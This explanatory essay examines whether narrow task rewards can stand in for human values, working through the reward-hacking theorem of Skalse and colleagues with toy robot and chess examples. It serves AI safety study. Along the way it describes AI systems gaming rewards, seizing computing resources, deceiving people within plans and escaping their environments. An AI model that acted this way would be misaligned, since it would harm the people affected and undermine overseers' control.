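# Can a narrow task reward safely stand in for broad human values?

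## What is being claimed about narrow rewards and broad values?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that increase the total. A human designer decides what earns the reward, usually with a single job in mind, such as winning a game or washing dishes. People also care about many things that such a reward leaves out, and the designer hopes that an agent trained on the one job will not harm those things.

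In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues argued that a narrow task reward cannot safely stand in for broad human values. They proved a theorem about pairs of rewards and applied it to the reward for a narrow task and a hypothetical reward that scores everything people value. The argument is short, but understanding it requires some technical terms.

### Rewards, returns and visit counts

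At each time step, a household robot that washes dishes is in some state, which describes its situation, such as where it stands, how many plates are dirty and how much charge its battery holds. The robot takes one of the actions available to it, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the policy could be to always wash, or to toss a coin to choose between washing and waiting.

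A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history. One point per clean plate is a Markov reward, but a bonus for keeping a promise from last week is one only if the state contains a record of the promise. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. The whole method rests on what they call the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

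Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ at 0.9, a robot that gets one point at every step forever collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The return J of a policy is the expected value of this discounted sum.

There is a second way to compute J, and the theorem depends on it. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. These are the policy's visit counts. Then

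J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. What the robot does is contained entirely in F, and what the designer decided to pay for is contained entirely in R. The return is linear in the visit counts: two more visits to an action add exactly twice what one more visit adds.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot's world has one state, a sink that never runs out of dirty plates, and three actions. The robot can wash quickly, which cleans two plates and breaks a glass; wash carefully, which cleans one plate and breaks nothing; or wait. A narrow task reward that counts clean plates gives these actions 2, 1 and 0. A broad values reward, which also takes in the glasses and their owner's feelings, gives them −1, 1 and 0. With γ at 0.9, the visit counts always add up to 10.

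| Policy | Visit counts (quick, careful, wait) | Return, narrow task reward | Return, broad values reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wash quickly | 10, 0, 0 | 20 | −10 |
| Always wash carefully | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Quick 30%, careful 50%, wait 20% | 3, 5, 2 | 11 | 2 |

### Specifying a task and encoding values

Researchers have wanted rewards to do two different jobs, one of which is to tell an agent what task to perform. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a model on a user's feedback to capture what the user intends, then training an agent to maximise that model's output. They separated the "What?", which the reward supplies, from the "How?", which the agent works out. Their examples range from ordering food to running a business. They set aside whose preferences should count.

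The other tradition starts from much more powerful systems. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered agents so capable that the fate of human values would depend on the agents' goals. A task description is not enough for such agents, because nothing else would protect whatever it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues cite Dewey for the idea of a reward that encodes broad human values, but Dewey's proposal matches that idea only loosely. Dewey thought that agents built to maximise reward would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, and proposed agents that instead learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes).

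In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described narrow and ambitious value learning as two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that the person is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws finer distinctions, listing six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's interests, and values. A reward for clean plates is at the instructions end of that list, and a reward for broad values is at the other end.

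Designers prefer to stay near the narrow end partly because success there is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The ambitious project requires settling questions on which people are uncertain and give inconsistent answers, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubted that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. Gabriel added the political difficulty that somebody has to choose the values, and it is not obvious who has the right to do so. A narrow reward seems to avoid these problems. Christiano was not sure that anything short of the ambitious approach would be enough in the end, but he thought researchers had dismissed the narrow one too quickly. For instance, a system could learn robustly that its user wants to remain in effective control of it without learning the user's views on population ethics.

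"Narrow" covers more in these writings than in the plate-counting example. Christiano's appointment example includes the condition that nobody is inconvenienced. The "correct" reward that Leike and colleagues hoped to learn would also penalise side effects and attempts to disable an off-switch. Even the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook might lose points when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. Designers have long included a little of the broad reward in the narrow one. The claim of Skalse and colleagues also covers these task rewards, as long as they still leave something out.

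### What makes two rewards a hackable pair

A proxy reward is one that a designer optimises in place of the true reward. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. Gabriel's example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when this could happen at all, so they defined a property of the two rewards themselves, before any training. Rewards R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂, are a hackable pair on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

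J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. The dishwashing robot's rewards are hackable. As the first two rows of the table show, switching from careful to quick washing raises the narrow return from 10 to 20 but lowers the broad return from 10 to −10. Two rewards can be unhackable even if one gives two policies the same score and the other doesn't.

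Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is trivial if every policy under consideration earns the same return, as when the robot gets one point per step whatever it does. A trivial reward never ranks one policy above another, so it cannot rank them in the wrong order. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. For example, doubling the points for each plate and adding a constant to every step changes the returns but not their order. The interesting question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist. A useful narrow reward would have to belong to one, because it must be informative enough to train on, simpler than the full range of human values, and never in conflict with them.

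The definition is symmetric. It does not distinguish the proxy from the true reward, and exchanging π and π′ turns the condition for (R₁, R₂) into the condition for (R₂, R₁). The narrow task reward and the broad values reward are therefore mutually hackable. Some change in the robot's behaviour cleans more plates but makes life in the house worse, and reversing that change improves life but cleans fewer plates. Skalse and colleagues admit that the symmetry is counter-intuitive, since designers worry about only one of the two directions. But any pair of policies that shows the worrying direction also shows the other, so restricting the definition to changes that raise the proxy would not alter which pairs of rewards count as hackable.

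### The argument, premise by premise

Near the end of their paper, Skalse and colleagues argue in a few sentences that the two rewards will "invariably be hackable". Their argument has the following steps.

1. On any sufficiently rich set of policies, two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent are a hackable pair.
2. The narrow task reward and the broad values reward are two such rewards, and real agents have a rich set of policies.
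3. A hackable proxy is not safe to optimise.
4. So rewards must encode broad human values, or designers must turn to something other than reward maximisation.

Step 1 is a theorem that relies on J being linear in the visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it unchanged but corrects a companion theorem about finite sets of policies. "Rich" here means that the set of policies contains an open set, within which the agent can shift its policy slightly in any direction and still be in the set.

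An example from Skalse and colleagues shows why the set of policies matters. Their robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight possible policies. The true reward is one point per room cleaned. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is narrower than the true reward but still unhackable, because any policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which offsets the lost point if it skips the kitchen. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (one point to zero) but lower on the true reward (one point to two).

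The safe case depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 under both the two-room proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the second earns more true reward.

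Most of step 2 is hard to deny. Neither reward is trivial, and a single example shows that they are not equivalent. Suppose the robot can finish the plates and then either leave the cat alone or step on it, with no effect on the plates. The two policies get the same score under the narrow reward but different scores under the broad one. The disputed part is the assumption, implicit in the phrase "broad values reward", that everything people care about can be expressed as a Markov reward. The argument needs this assumption because the theorem concerns pairs of Markov rewards, and Skalse and colleagues note that other scholars reject it.

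Step 3 is the weakest. Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Yet in discussing the limits of their work, they say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and for reasons like this they caution against drawing any strong conclusions from it. Whether step 3 holds depends largely on what "safe" means. If a proxy is safe only when training on it could not possibly push the agent in a bad direction, step 3 is true almost by definition. They used this strict standard, which assumes nothing about the path training takes, because nobody can predict well which policies a modern training run will pass through. If "safe" means that the trained agent will probably do no serious harm, step 3 is a claim about how training turns out, which the theorem does not prove.

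According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), knowing that two rewards are hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test for hackability, as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They require the proxy and the true reward to be correlated on a reference policy, and count the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true return than the reference policy.

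The two tests can give different results. Suppose quick washing only chips an occasional plate, so the broad values reward gives it 0.5 per step instead of −1. The pair is still hackable in the original sense, because always washing quickly earns a narrow return of 20 and a broad return of 5, while always washing carefully earns 10 on both. But if the reference robot washes quickly half the time and waits the other half, its broad return is 2.5, and training it to maximise clean plates would raise that to 5. The owner would be better off than before, though worse off than with the best possible robot.

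The first option in step 4's conclusion is more demanding than it sounds. A reward is either hackable or not, so by step 1 a reward that captures nearly all of human values is as hackable as one that counts plates. Only a reward that ranks every policy exactly as the true one does would be unhackable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. Skalse and colleagues call the task challenging, "perhaps intractably so", and lean towards the second option, which includes methods such as imitation learning, where the agent copies demonstrations. They also mention an option that step 4 omits, which is to keep maximising the narrow reward but limit the set of policies the agent can follow.

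## Why does the claim follow from the mathematics?

The claim rests on one theorem, and the cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues illustrates the idea behind it. We can describe the robot's plan with three numbers, its probabilities of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward is also three numbers, the points for cleaning each room. The return is the sum of each room's probability times its points. The true reward is [1, 1, 1].

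| What the robot does | Attic-only proxy [1, 0, 0] | Two-room proxy [1, 1, 0] | True reward [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic and the bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleans all three rooms five times in six, otherwise nothing | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

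The attic-only proxy is hackable even without chance. The two-room proxy is hackable only with it, as the second and fifth rows show.

Skalse and colleagues suggest picturing the eight plans as the corners of a cube. By randomizing, the robot can also reach every point inside the cube. Each of these points lies on a flat sheet of plans that all earn the same true return, and on another sheet of plans that all earn the same proxy return. The sheets tilt differently because the proxy ignores the kitchen. Any plan above one sheet and below the other forms a reversed pair with the original point. Because the cube is solid, it always contains such plans, even when all eight corners lie outside the gap between the sheets.

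### Coarser scores fail too

A designer can also simplify a reward by keeping every room and ignoring small differences between them. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the reward gives one point for each. This is safe among the eight plans because any two rooms are worth more than any one. It would not be safe if the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2, because the attic and bedroom together would earn more points than the kitchen but be worth only 2.5. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains. They found no simple rule that settles every case without comparing all the sets of rooms.

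Even the safe version can give a higher reward for less valuable work if the robot sometimes acts at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten earns an average of 1.1 points for work worth 1.15, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point for work worth 2.

The same thing happens with rewards that vary smoothly. In another example from the paper, an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay. The true reward is a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function with one low and one high level. Moving to a position with a higher true reward never lowers the proxy, so the simplification looks harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a workshop version of the paper, explain what goes wrong using three neighbouring positions, A, B and C. They compare staying at B with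 moving to A or C on the toss of a coin.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bell curve gives A, B and C the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the step function gives them 0, 1 and 1. The gamble is worth 0.45 on average under the bell curve, and staying is worth 0.4. Under the step function, the gamble is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 1. The proxy keeps the order of the three positions but not the sizes of the gaps between them, which affect the average. Anyone who chooses a reward for an agent that can act at random is therefore ranking gambles as well as outcomes, even if they don't mean to.

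### What the theorem states

The theorem generalises these examples to every environment that meets a few conditions. The environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and the agent can reach every state. Average rewards are finite, and the discount rate is below 1. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues then states:

*If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it.*

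The theorem implies that two rewards are hackable if they are neither trivial nor equivalent. This holds regardless of how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so with |S| states and |A| actions, |S|(|A| − 1) of them can vary freely. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, all sufficiently small changes to these free probabilities, in any combination, give another policy in the set. Every policy in an open set must therefore give every action a positive probability, since a probability of zero could not go down. The set of all policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a positive probability.

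According to the paper's abstract, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if "one of them is constant". This omits the theorem's exception for equivalent rewards. For example, one point per plate and two points per plate are unhackable, though neither reward is constant. Skalse and colleagues used the same wording in the workshop version. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also omits the exception, summarising the result as ruling out any non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates the result with both exceptions, for constant and equivalent rewards.

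The slip doesn't affect the theorem, but the missing case matters for the argument about values. An agent learns nothing from a trivial reward, so a useful narrow reward could be unhackable only if it were equivalent to the broad one. The claim therefore depends on showing that the two are not equivalent.

### A short proof for agents with a memory

The theorem is easiest to prove for history-dependent policies, which can base each action on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy can, for example, toss a coin at the start and stick to one of two plans from then on. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable over all history-dependent policies.

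If R₁ and R₂ never rank two policies in opposite order, some policy is best by both. Among the policies that are best by R₁, the one with the highest R₂ return is also best by R₂ overall. Any policy outside that group does worse by R₁, so if it did better by R₂, the rewards would rank the two policies in opposite order. The same reasoning finds a policy that is worst by both rewards.

Suppose the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy π therefore has the same R₁ return as exactly one of these mixtures, with λ = α, and the same R₂ return as exactly one, with λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which is impossible for an unhackable pair. So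 α = β for every policy, which means that each policy is at the same point between worst and best under both rewards, and the rewards are equivalent.

The cleaning robot provides an example of the halfway mixture. Under both the two-room proxy and the true reward, cleaning nothing scores lowest and cleaning everything scores highest. Cleaning just the attic and the bedroom is two-thirds of the way up the true scale and at the top of the proxy scale. Halfway between two-thirds and one is five-sixths, so the mixture in the last row of the table cleans everything with probability five-sixths and nothing otherwise. Training that moved the robot from that mixture to cleaning just the attic and the bedroom would raise the proxy reward by a third of a point and lower the true reward by half a point.

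Skalse and colleagues write that this argument does not apply to stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. Mixing two stationary policies usually gives one that is not stationary. For example, an agent in a hallway that follows an equal mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction once and keeps to it. An agent that instead averages the two policies' action probabilities chooses again at every step and moves back and forth around its starting point.

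There is an easy way around this difficulty, at least for the set of all stationary policies. The return depends only on the visit counts, and every history-dependent policy has a stationary policy with the same visit counts. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states this as a known fact and credits a 1988 proof by Borkar. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there:

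π(a | s) = F(s, a) / Σ F(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the hallway. The matching policy tosses a coin in the middle, always goes left from any spot to the left of it, and always goes right from any spot to the right. It needs no memory, because the agent's position already shows how the coin fell. Replacing each mixture with its stationary match makes the short proof work for all stationary policies.

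### The proof for a small patch of policies

The short proof is not enough for the smaller sets that Theorem 1 also covers. If the robot can only slightly adjust its current policy, for example, the best and worst policies and their mixtures may be far outside the set it can reach. Skalse and colleagues require only that the set contain an open subset.

The proof works with visit counts, so it first shows that an open patch of policies produces an open patch of visit counts. Inside the patch every action has a positive chance, so the agent visits every state. Dividing the visits to an action by the visits to its state then gives back the policy, so no two policies in the patch share the same visit counts. There are |S||A| counts, and each state imposes one equation. Its total visits must equal its chance of being the starting state plus the discounted visits that flow into it. That leaves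 |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, as many as the policies have. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, guarantees that a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension turns open sets into open sets. This is easy to see for the one-state dishwashing robot, because its visit counts are its action probabilities times 10.

The main proof starts from two rewards R₁ and R₂ that are non-trivial and unhackable on the set. It shows that any two policies π and π′ that tie under R₁ also tie under R₂.

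1. **Make small copies inside the patch.** The two policies may lie far from the patch. Choose a point inside the patch of visit counts, and move from it a tiny fraction δ of the way towards the visit counts of π. Starting again from the same point, move the same fraction towards those of π′. If δ is small enough, both end points are still in the patch, so they belong to real policies that the agent can follow.
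2. **Compare the level planes.** Through the copy of π, draw the plane of all visit counts with the same R₁ return, and the plane of all those with the same R₂ return. If the planes differ, they cross, and they form a wedge in which R₁ is higher and R₂ is lower than at the copy. Part of that wedge lies inside the patch, so some policy there forms a reversed pair with the copy. An unhackable pair of rewards allows no reversed pairs, so the planes must be the same.
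3. **Scale back up.** The return is linear in the visit counts, so the gap in R₁ between the copies is δ times the gap between π and π′, which is zero. Both copies therefore lie on the same R₁ plane. That plane is also the R₂ plane, so the copies tie under R₂. Dividing by δ shows that π and π′ tie under R₂ as well.

Swapping R₁ and R₂ in the argument shows that any two policies tied under R₂ are also tied under R₁. The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since they never put a pair of policies in opposite order, they rank all policies identically.

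The last step uses linearity to extend a fact about a tiny patch to the whole set. Because of linearity, if two rewards disagree about any change in behaviour, even a drastic one, they also disagree about some small change inside the patch.

### A change that raises one reward and lowers the other

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, and a short calculation finds one. For a given reward, the ranking of two policies depends only on the difference between their visit counts. The dishwashing robot's visit counts always add up to 10, so the differences between two policies' counts add up to zero. Adding the same bonus to all three actions therefore cannot affect the ranking. Removing such irrelevant parts of the reward, a step called projection, leaves the part that points in a direction in which the visit counts can change.

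Let n be the projected narrow reward and b the projected broad reward, each scaled to length 1. Neither is zero before scaling, because neither reward is trivial. Let θ be the angle between them, so that n · b = cos θ. Now change the visit counts a little in the direction n − b. Per unit of change, the two returns move by

n · (n − b) = 1 − cos θ,

b · (n − b) = cos θ − 1.

The narrow return rises by 1 − cos θ and the broad return falls by the same amount, which is positive unless θ is zero.

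The dishwashing robot's narrow reward for washing quickly, washing carefully and waiting was (2, 1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0, −1). The broad reward, (−1, 1, 0), already averages zero. The angle between these two centered rewards is 120 degrees, and n − b points along (2, −1, −1), which means more quick washing and less of the other two. The last robot in the earlier dishwashing table had visit counts of (3, 5, 2), a narrow return of 11 and a broad return of 2. Moving it in that direction to (5, 4, 1) raises the narrow return to 14 and lowers the broad return to −1.

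The direction n − b does not depend on where the agent starts. It works from any policy that gives every action some chance, including a very good one, as long as the step is small enough. At a policy that rules some actions out, the agent may be unable to move that way. Karwowski and colleagues describe the visit counts of all policies as filling a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. From inside the solid, the agent can move a small distance in any direction, but from a face or corner, some directions lead outside the solid.

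Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their formal definition needs a small correction because it projects rewards onto the span of the visit counts, which is one dimension too large. Under that definition, adding the same bonus to every step would change the angle without changing any ranking. The result holds if rewards are projected onto the space of possible changes in visit counts, as above.

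The calculation also explains why a nearly perfect reward can still be hacked. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot gives a reward of 0.9 for the kitchen and 1 for each of the other two rooms, when cleaning any room is worth 1. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is about 3 degrees, and 1 − cos θ is about 0.001. The pair is still hackable because cleaning the attic 95% of the time scores 0.95 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0.9, even though their true values are 0.95 and 1. How much harm such a disagreement does is a separate question.

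The calculation also doesn't show that training will move in the direction n − b. An agent that climbs the narrow reward as steeply as possible moves along n while nothing blocks it, and the broad return changes by cos θ for each unit moved. If θ is below 90 degrees, the broad return goes up.

### Why a narrow reward is never equivalent to a broad one

The last step is to rule out the exception that the abstract omitted. The cat example already does this, because it has two policies that earn the same narrow reward but different broad rewards.

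A little randomness turns a tie under the narrow reward into a reversal of the broad reward's ranking. Suppose a considerate robot earns 10 on both rewards, and a second robot washes just as carefully but steps on the cat, which lowers its broad return to 2. Their narrow returns tie at 10. Now let the considerate robot wait instead of washing one time in a hundred, which lowers both of its returns to 9.9. The narrow reward ranks the robot that steps on the cat higher, by 10 to 9.9, and the broad reward ranks it far lower, by 2 to 9.9. Under the narrow reward, even the smallest improvement on the task outweighs any amount of harm to something the reward leaves out, because that harm doesn't lower the narrow return.

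One might still wonder whether some clever rewriting could make a narrow reward equivalent to the broad one. Skalse and colleagues give the complete list of changes that leave the ranking of policies alone, a result they take from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one turns into the other through some combination of these changes:

- **Positive scaling.** The designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
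- **Potential shaping.** The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. A robot might earn a bonus for approaching the sink, for example, and pay it back on leaving.
- **Redistribution over next states.** The designer moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Ten points for an outcome that happens half the time can become five points every time.

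None of the changes on this list can make the ranking from a reward for plates reflect a cat's welfare. They alter how a designer writes down the ranking and how quickly an agent might learn it, but the ranking stays as narrow as before. Shaping also gives a second reason why "constant" is too loose a word for a trivial reward, since a reward made only of shaping terms can vary from step to step and still give every policy the same return.

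The argument depends on what the agent can do. If the house has no cat, or the robot can never affect the cat, leaving the cat out of the reward doesn't change how policies are ranked. A narrow reward is equivalent to the broad one if, across every available policy, the broad return is a fixed amount plus a fixed positive multiple of the narrow return. That could be true in a toy environment with one thing worth caring about. In an ordinary home, a robot that can wash dishes can also break glasses, block doorways and wake people up, and it can do more or less of each without changing the number of clean plates.

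### A more general theorem from 2026

In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reached the theorem by a different route. The paper is mainly about mistakes about how the world works rather than what is valuable. A world model is an agent's prediction of how its environment will respond to its actions. For example, a dishwashing robot might plan with a model in which glasses survive quick washing. The paper defines two models as exploitable if, for the same reward, one policy does better than another under the first model but worse than it under the second. A hackable pair is defined the same way, but with two rewards instead of two world models.

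The 2022 proof does not extend to world models because it needs the level planes of both rewards to lie in a single space of visit counts. The same policy has different visit counts under two world models, so the planes have no common space. The 2026 proof uses the action probabilities directly, and the returns are curved as functions of those probabilities.

The expected return from each state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them expresses J as a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function on a small patch determines its behaviour everywhere.

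The proof then compares the gradients of J₁ and J₂, the directions in which each return rises fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at any policy in the patch, some direction raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step forward and a small step back along that direction give two policies that J₁ and J₂ rank in opposite order. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the patch, and rigidity extends this agreement to all policies that give every action some chance. Among these policies, J₂ stays constant along any path on which J₁ does, and such a path connects any two policies with the same J₁. So J₂ depends only on J₁, and rises whenever J₁ does. Continuity extends this result to the remaining policies, so the two returns rank all policies identically.

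If two returns are neither trivial nor equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open set, then the returns rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. This general theorem holds whether the returns differ because of their rewards or their world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the 2022 theorem as a corollary of it.

This is good support for the theorem, though not a fully independent check. To show that the paths of constant return connect, the new proof uses the 2022 result that visit counts and policies match one to one on open sets. For the set of all policies, the short proof by mixing is a check that does not need that result.

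The general theorem also implies that rewarding the right thing may not be enough. Suppose designers wrote down a perfect reward for broad values and gave it to a household robot that plans with an imperfect world model. Unless the model ranked all policies in the same order as their real value, or ranked them all equally, some change in behaviour would look like an improvement in the robot's plans but make life in the house worse.

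## Can limiting what the agent can do make a narrow reward safe?

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment and a set of policies, so the same two rewards can be hackable in one setting and unhackable in another. A designer who cannot write a better reward could therefore limit the agent to a smaller environment or fewer policies.

### A world that contains only a chessboard

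Suppose an agent's whole environment is a game of chess. The states are the positions of the pieces, the actions are the legal moves, and the opponent's replies are part of how the environment responds. The narrow reward is one point for a win and nothing for any other result. No move can affect people's health, homes or friendships, because they are not part of this environment. The pair of rewards is unhackable if people don't care how the game ends, which makes the broad values reward trivial, or if they care only that the agent wins, which makes it equivalent to the narrow reward.

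The theorem still applies here because the agent can randomize its moves and its set of policies contains an open set. The narrow reward is safe because so little is at stake in this world that the broad reward falls under one of the theorem's two exceptions.

The narrow reward has to match the broad one exactly, though. Suppose both give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but the narrow reward gives 0.5 for a draw while the broad one, which reflects what people value, gives 0.7. Without discounting, a cautious policy that always draws earns 0.5 on the narrow reward and 0.7 on the broad one. A bold policy that wins six games in ten and loses the rest averages 0.6 on both. The narrow reward therefore favours the bold policy even though people would prefer the cautious one, so the designer has to get the value of a draw right even on a bare board.

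Suppose the agent can now also take over all the processors in a family's computer before a game, which raises its chance of winning from 60% to 61% but destroys the family's photographs. If people value a win at 1 and the loss of the photographs at −5, this action raises the narrow return from 0.60 to 0.61 and lowers the broad return from 0.60 to −4.39. The pair is now hackable, although the narrow reward is still one point for a win. It would be hackable even if the new action didn't help with chess, because a tie under the narrow reward and a little randomness are enough, as with the robot that stepped on the cat.

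Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls a more extreme version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested around 1990. An agent whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A program that can only move pieces can't reach any such resources, but one with a bank account and an internet connection can. A narrow reward that is harmless in a restricted environment can become hackable when the agent can affect more of the world, as it can in most of the jobs people want done, such as washing dishes or running a business.

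### The case for bounded tasks

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* is the best-known case for keeping AI systems in narrow worlds. It proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists of many services, each built for a particular task, instead of one agent with open-ended goals. Rohin Shah's summary of the same title defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

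The argument is mainly that an agent has an incentive to gather resources or protect itself from shutdown only if its goal extends far enough into the future for these steps to help achieve it. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and Drexler points out that making it more intelligent would not change this. Acquiring resources would be wasted effort for such a system.

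Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation can make a bounded system safer if its objective penalises resource use and side effects that matter to people. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers because everything in it serves speed, and training that penalises unnecessary computation would similarly leave a translation system unable to plan a vehicle's route. Developers can also control what information enters and leaves a system. It cannot use or pass on information it never received, and without lasting memory it cannot accumulate knowledge across tasks.

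These are good reasons to expect less harm from a bounded system, but they don't make its reward unhackable. Drexler writes that distant effects of a bounded task will be "unintended, not actively optimized", but a pair of rewards can be hackable even if nothing optimises for harm.

Unlike a chess program, a system that only translates text can affect people's health, because people act on what they read. Suppose the system earns reward for matching a reference translation. Two translations of a medicine label might differ by one word and score almost the same, though one gives the wrong dose.

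Penalizing side effects differs from limiting what the agent can do, because it changes the reward. Drexler points to models that predict what people would approve of as a way to assess how bad side effects are. Adding such a model to a task reward restores some of the values that the task reward left out. By the theorem, the combined reward is still hackable unless it ranks every policy as the broad reward does. It may well be a much better reward, but then the improvement comes partly from broader values as well as from limiting what the agent can do.

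Drexler doesn't claim that bounded tasks remove all danger. One of the report's examples is a reinforcement learning system that can read from and write to the internet, and whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. That objective is as simple as counting plates, but almost everything people value is within the system's reach. Drexler also warns about systems with human-like skills that act in the physical world or influence people. XiaoIce's developers, for instance, trained the chatbot to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going for as long as possible.

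Limiting how long a service runs does not limit the effects of its output. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined a service that produces a plan to cure cancer. The service might stop after an hour, but the plan could take years to carry out and could include deceiving people who would object to it. Shah conceded the point and replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service. Shah expected them to be easier to notice and fix there, but could not fully explain why.

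Shah also doubted that separate services would remain competitive. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems assembled from specialised parts, and Shah expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one. If Shah is right, developers who keep their systems in narrow environments will give up performance.

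### When the modelled world is not the real one

Any proof that a narrow reward is unhackable is about a model of the environment. A designer might model a chess program's world as 64 squares, but the program runs on a real computer, which uses electricity, may have a network connection and has people nearby. AI agents have sometimes escaped the environments their developers intended for them.

We can use the general theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* to work out what happens when the designer's model is wrong. Suppose the designer includes the family's photographs in the model but wrongly assumes that no action can affect them. In the model, the photographs then add the same amount to every policy's broad return. If people otherwise care only that the agent wins, the narrow and broad rewards are equivalent in the model, so the designer concludes that winning is safe to optimise.

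In reality, taking over the processors destroys the photographs, so the broad return ranks policies differently in the real world than in the model. The general theorem then implies that some policy wins more games than another in the model but is worse in the real house.

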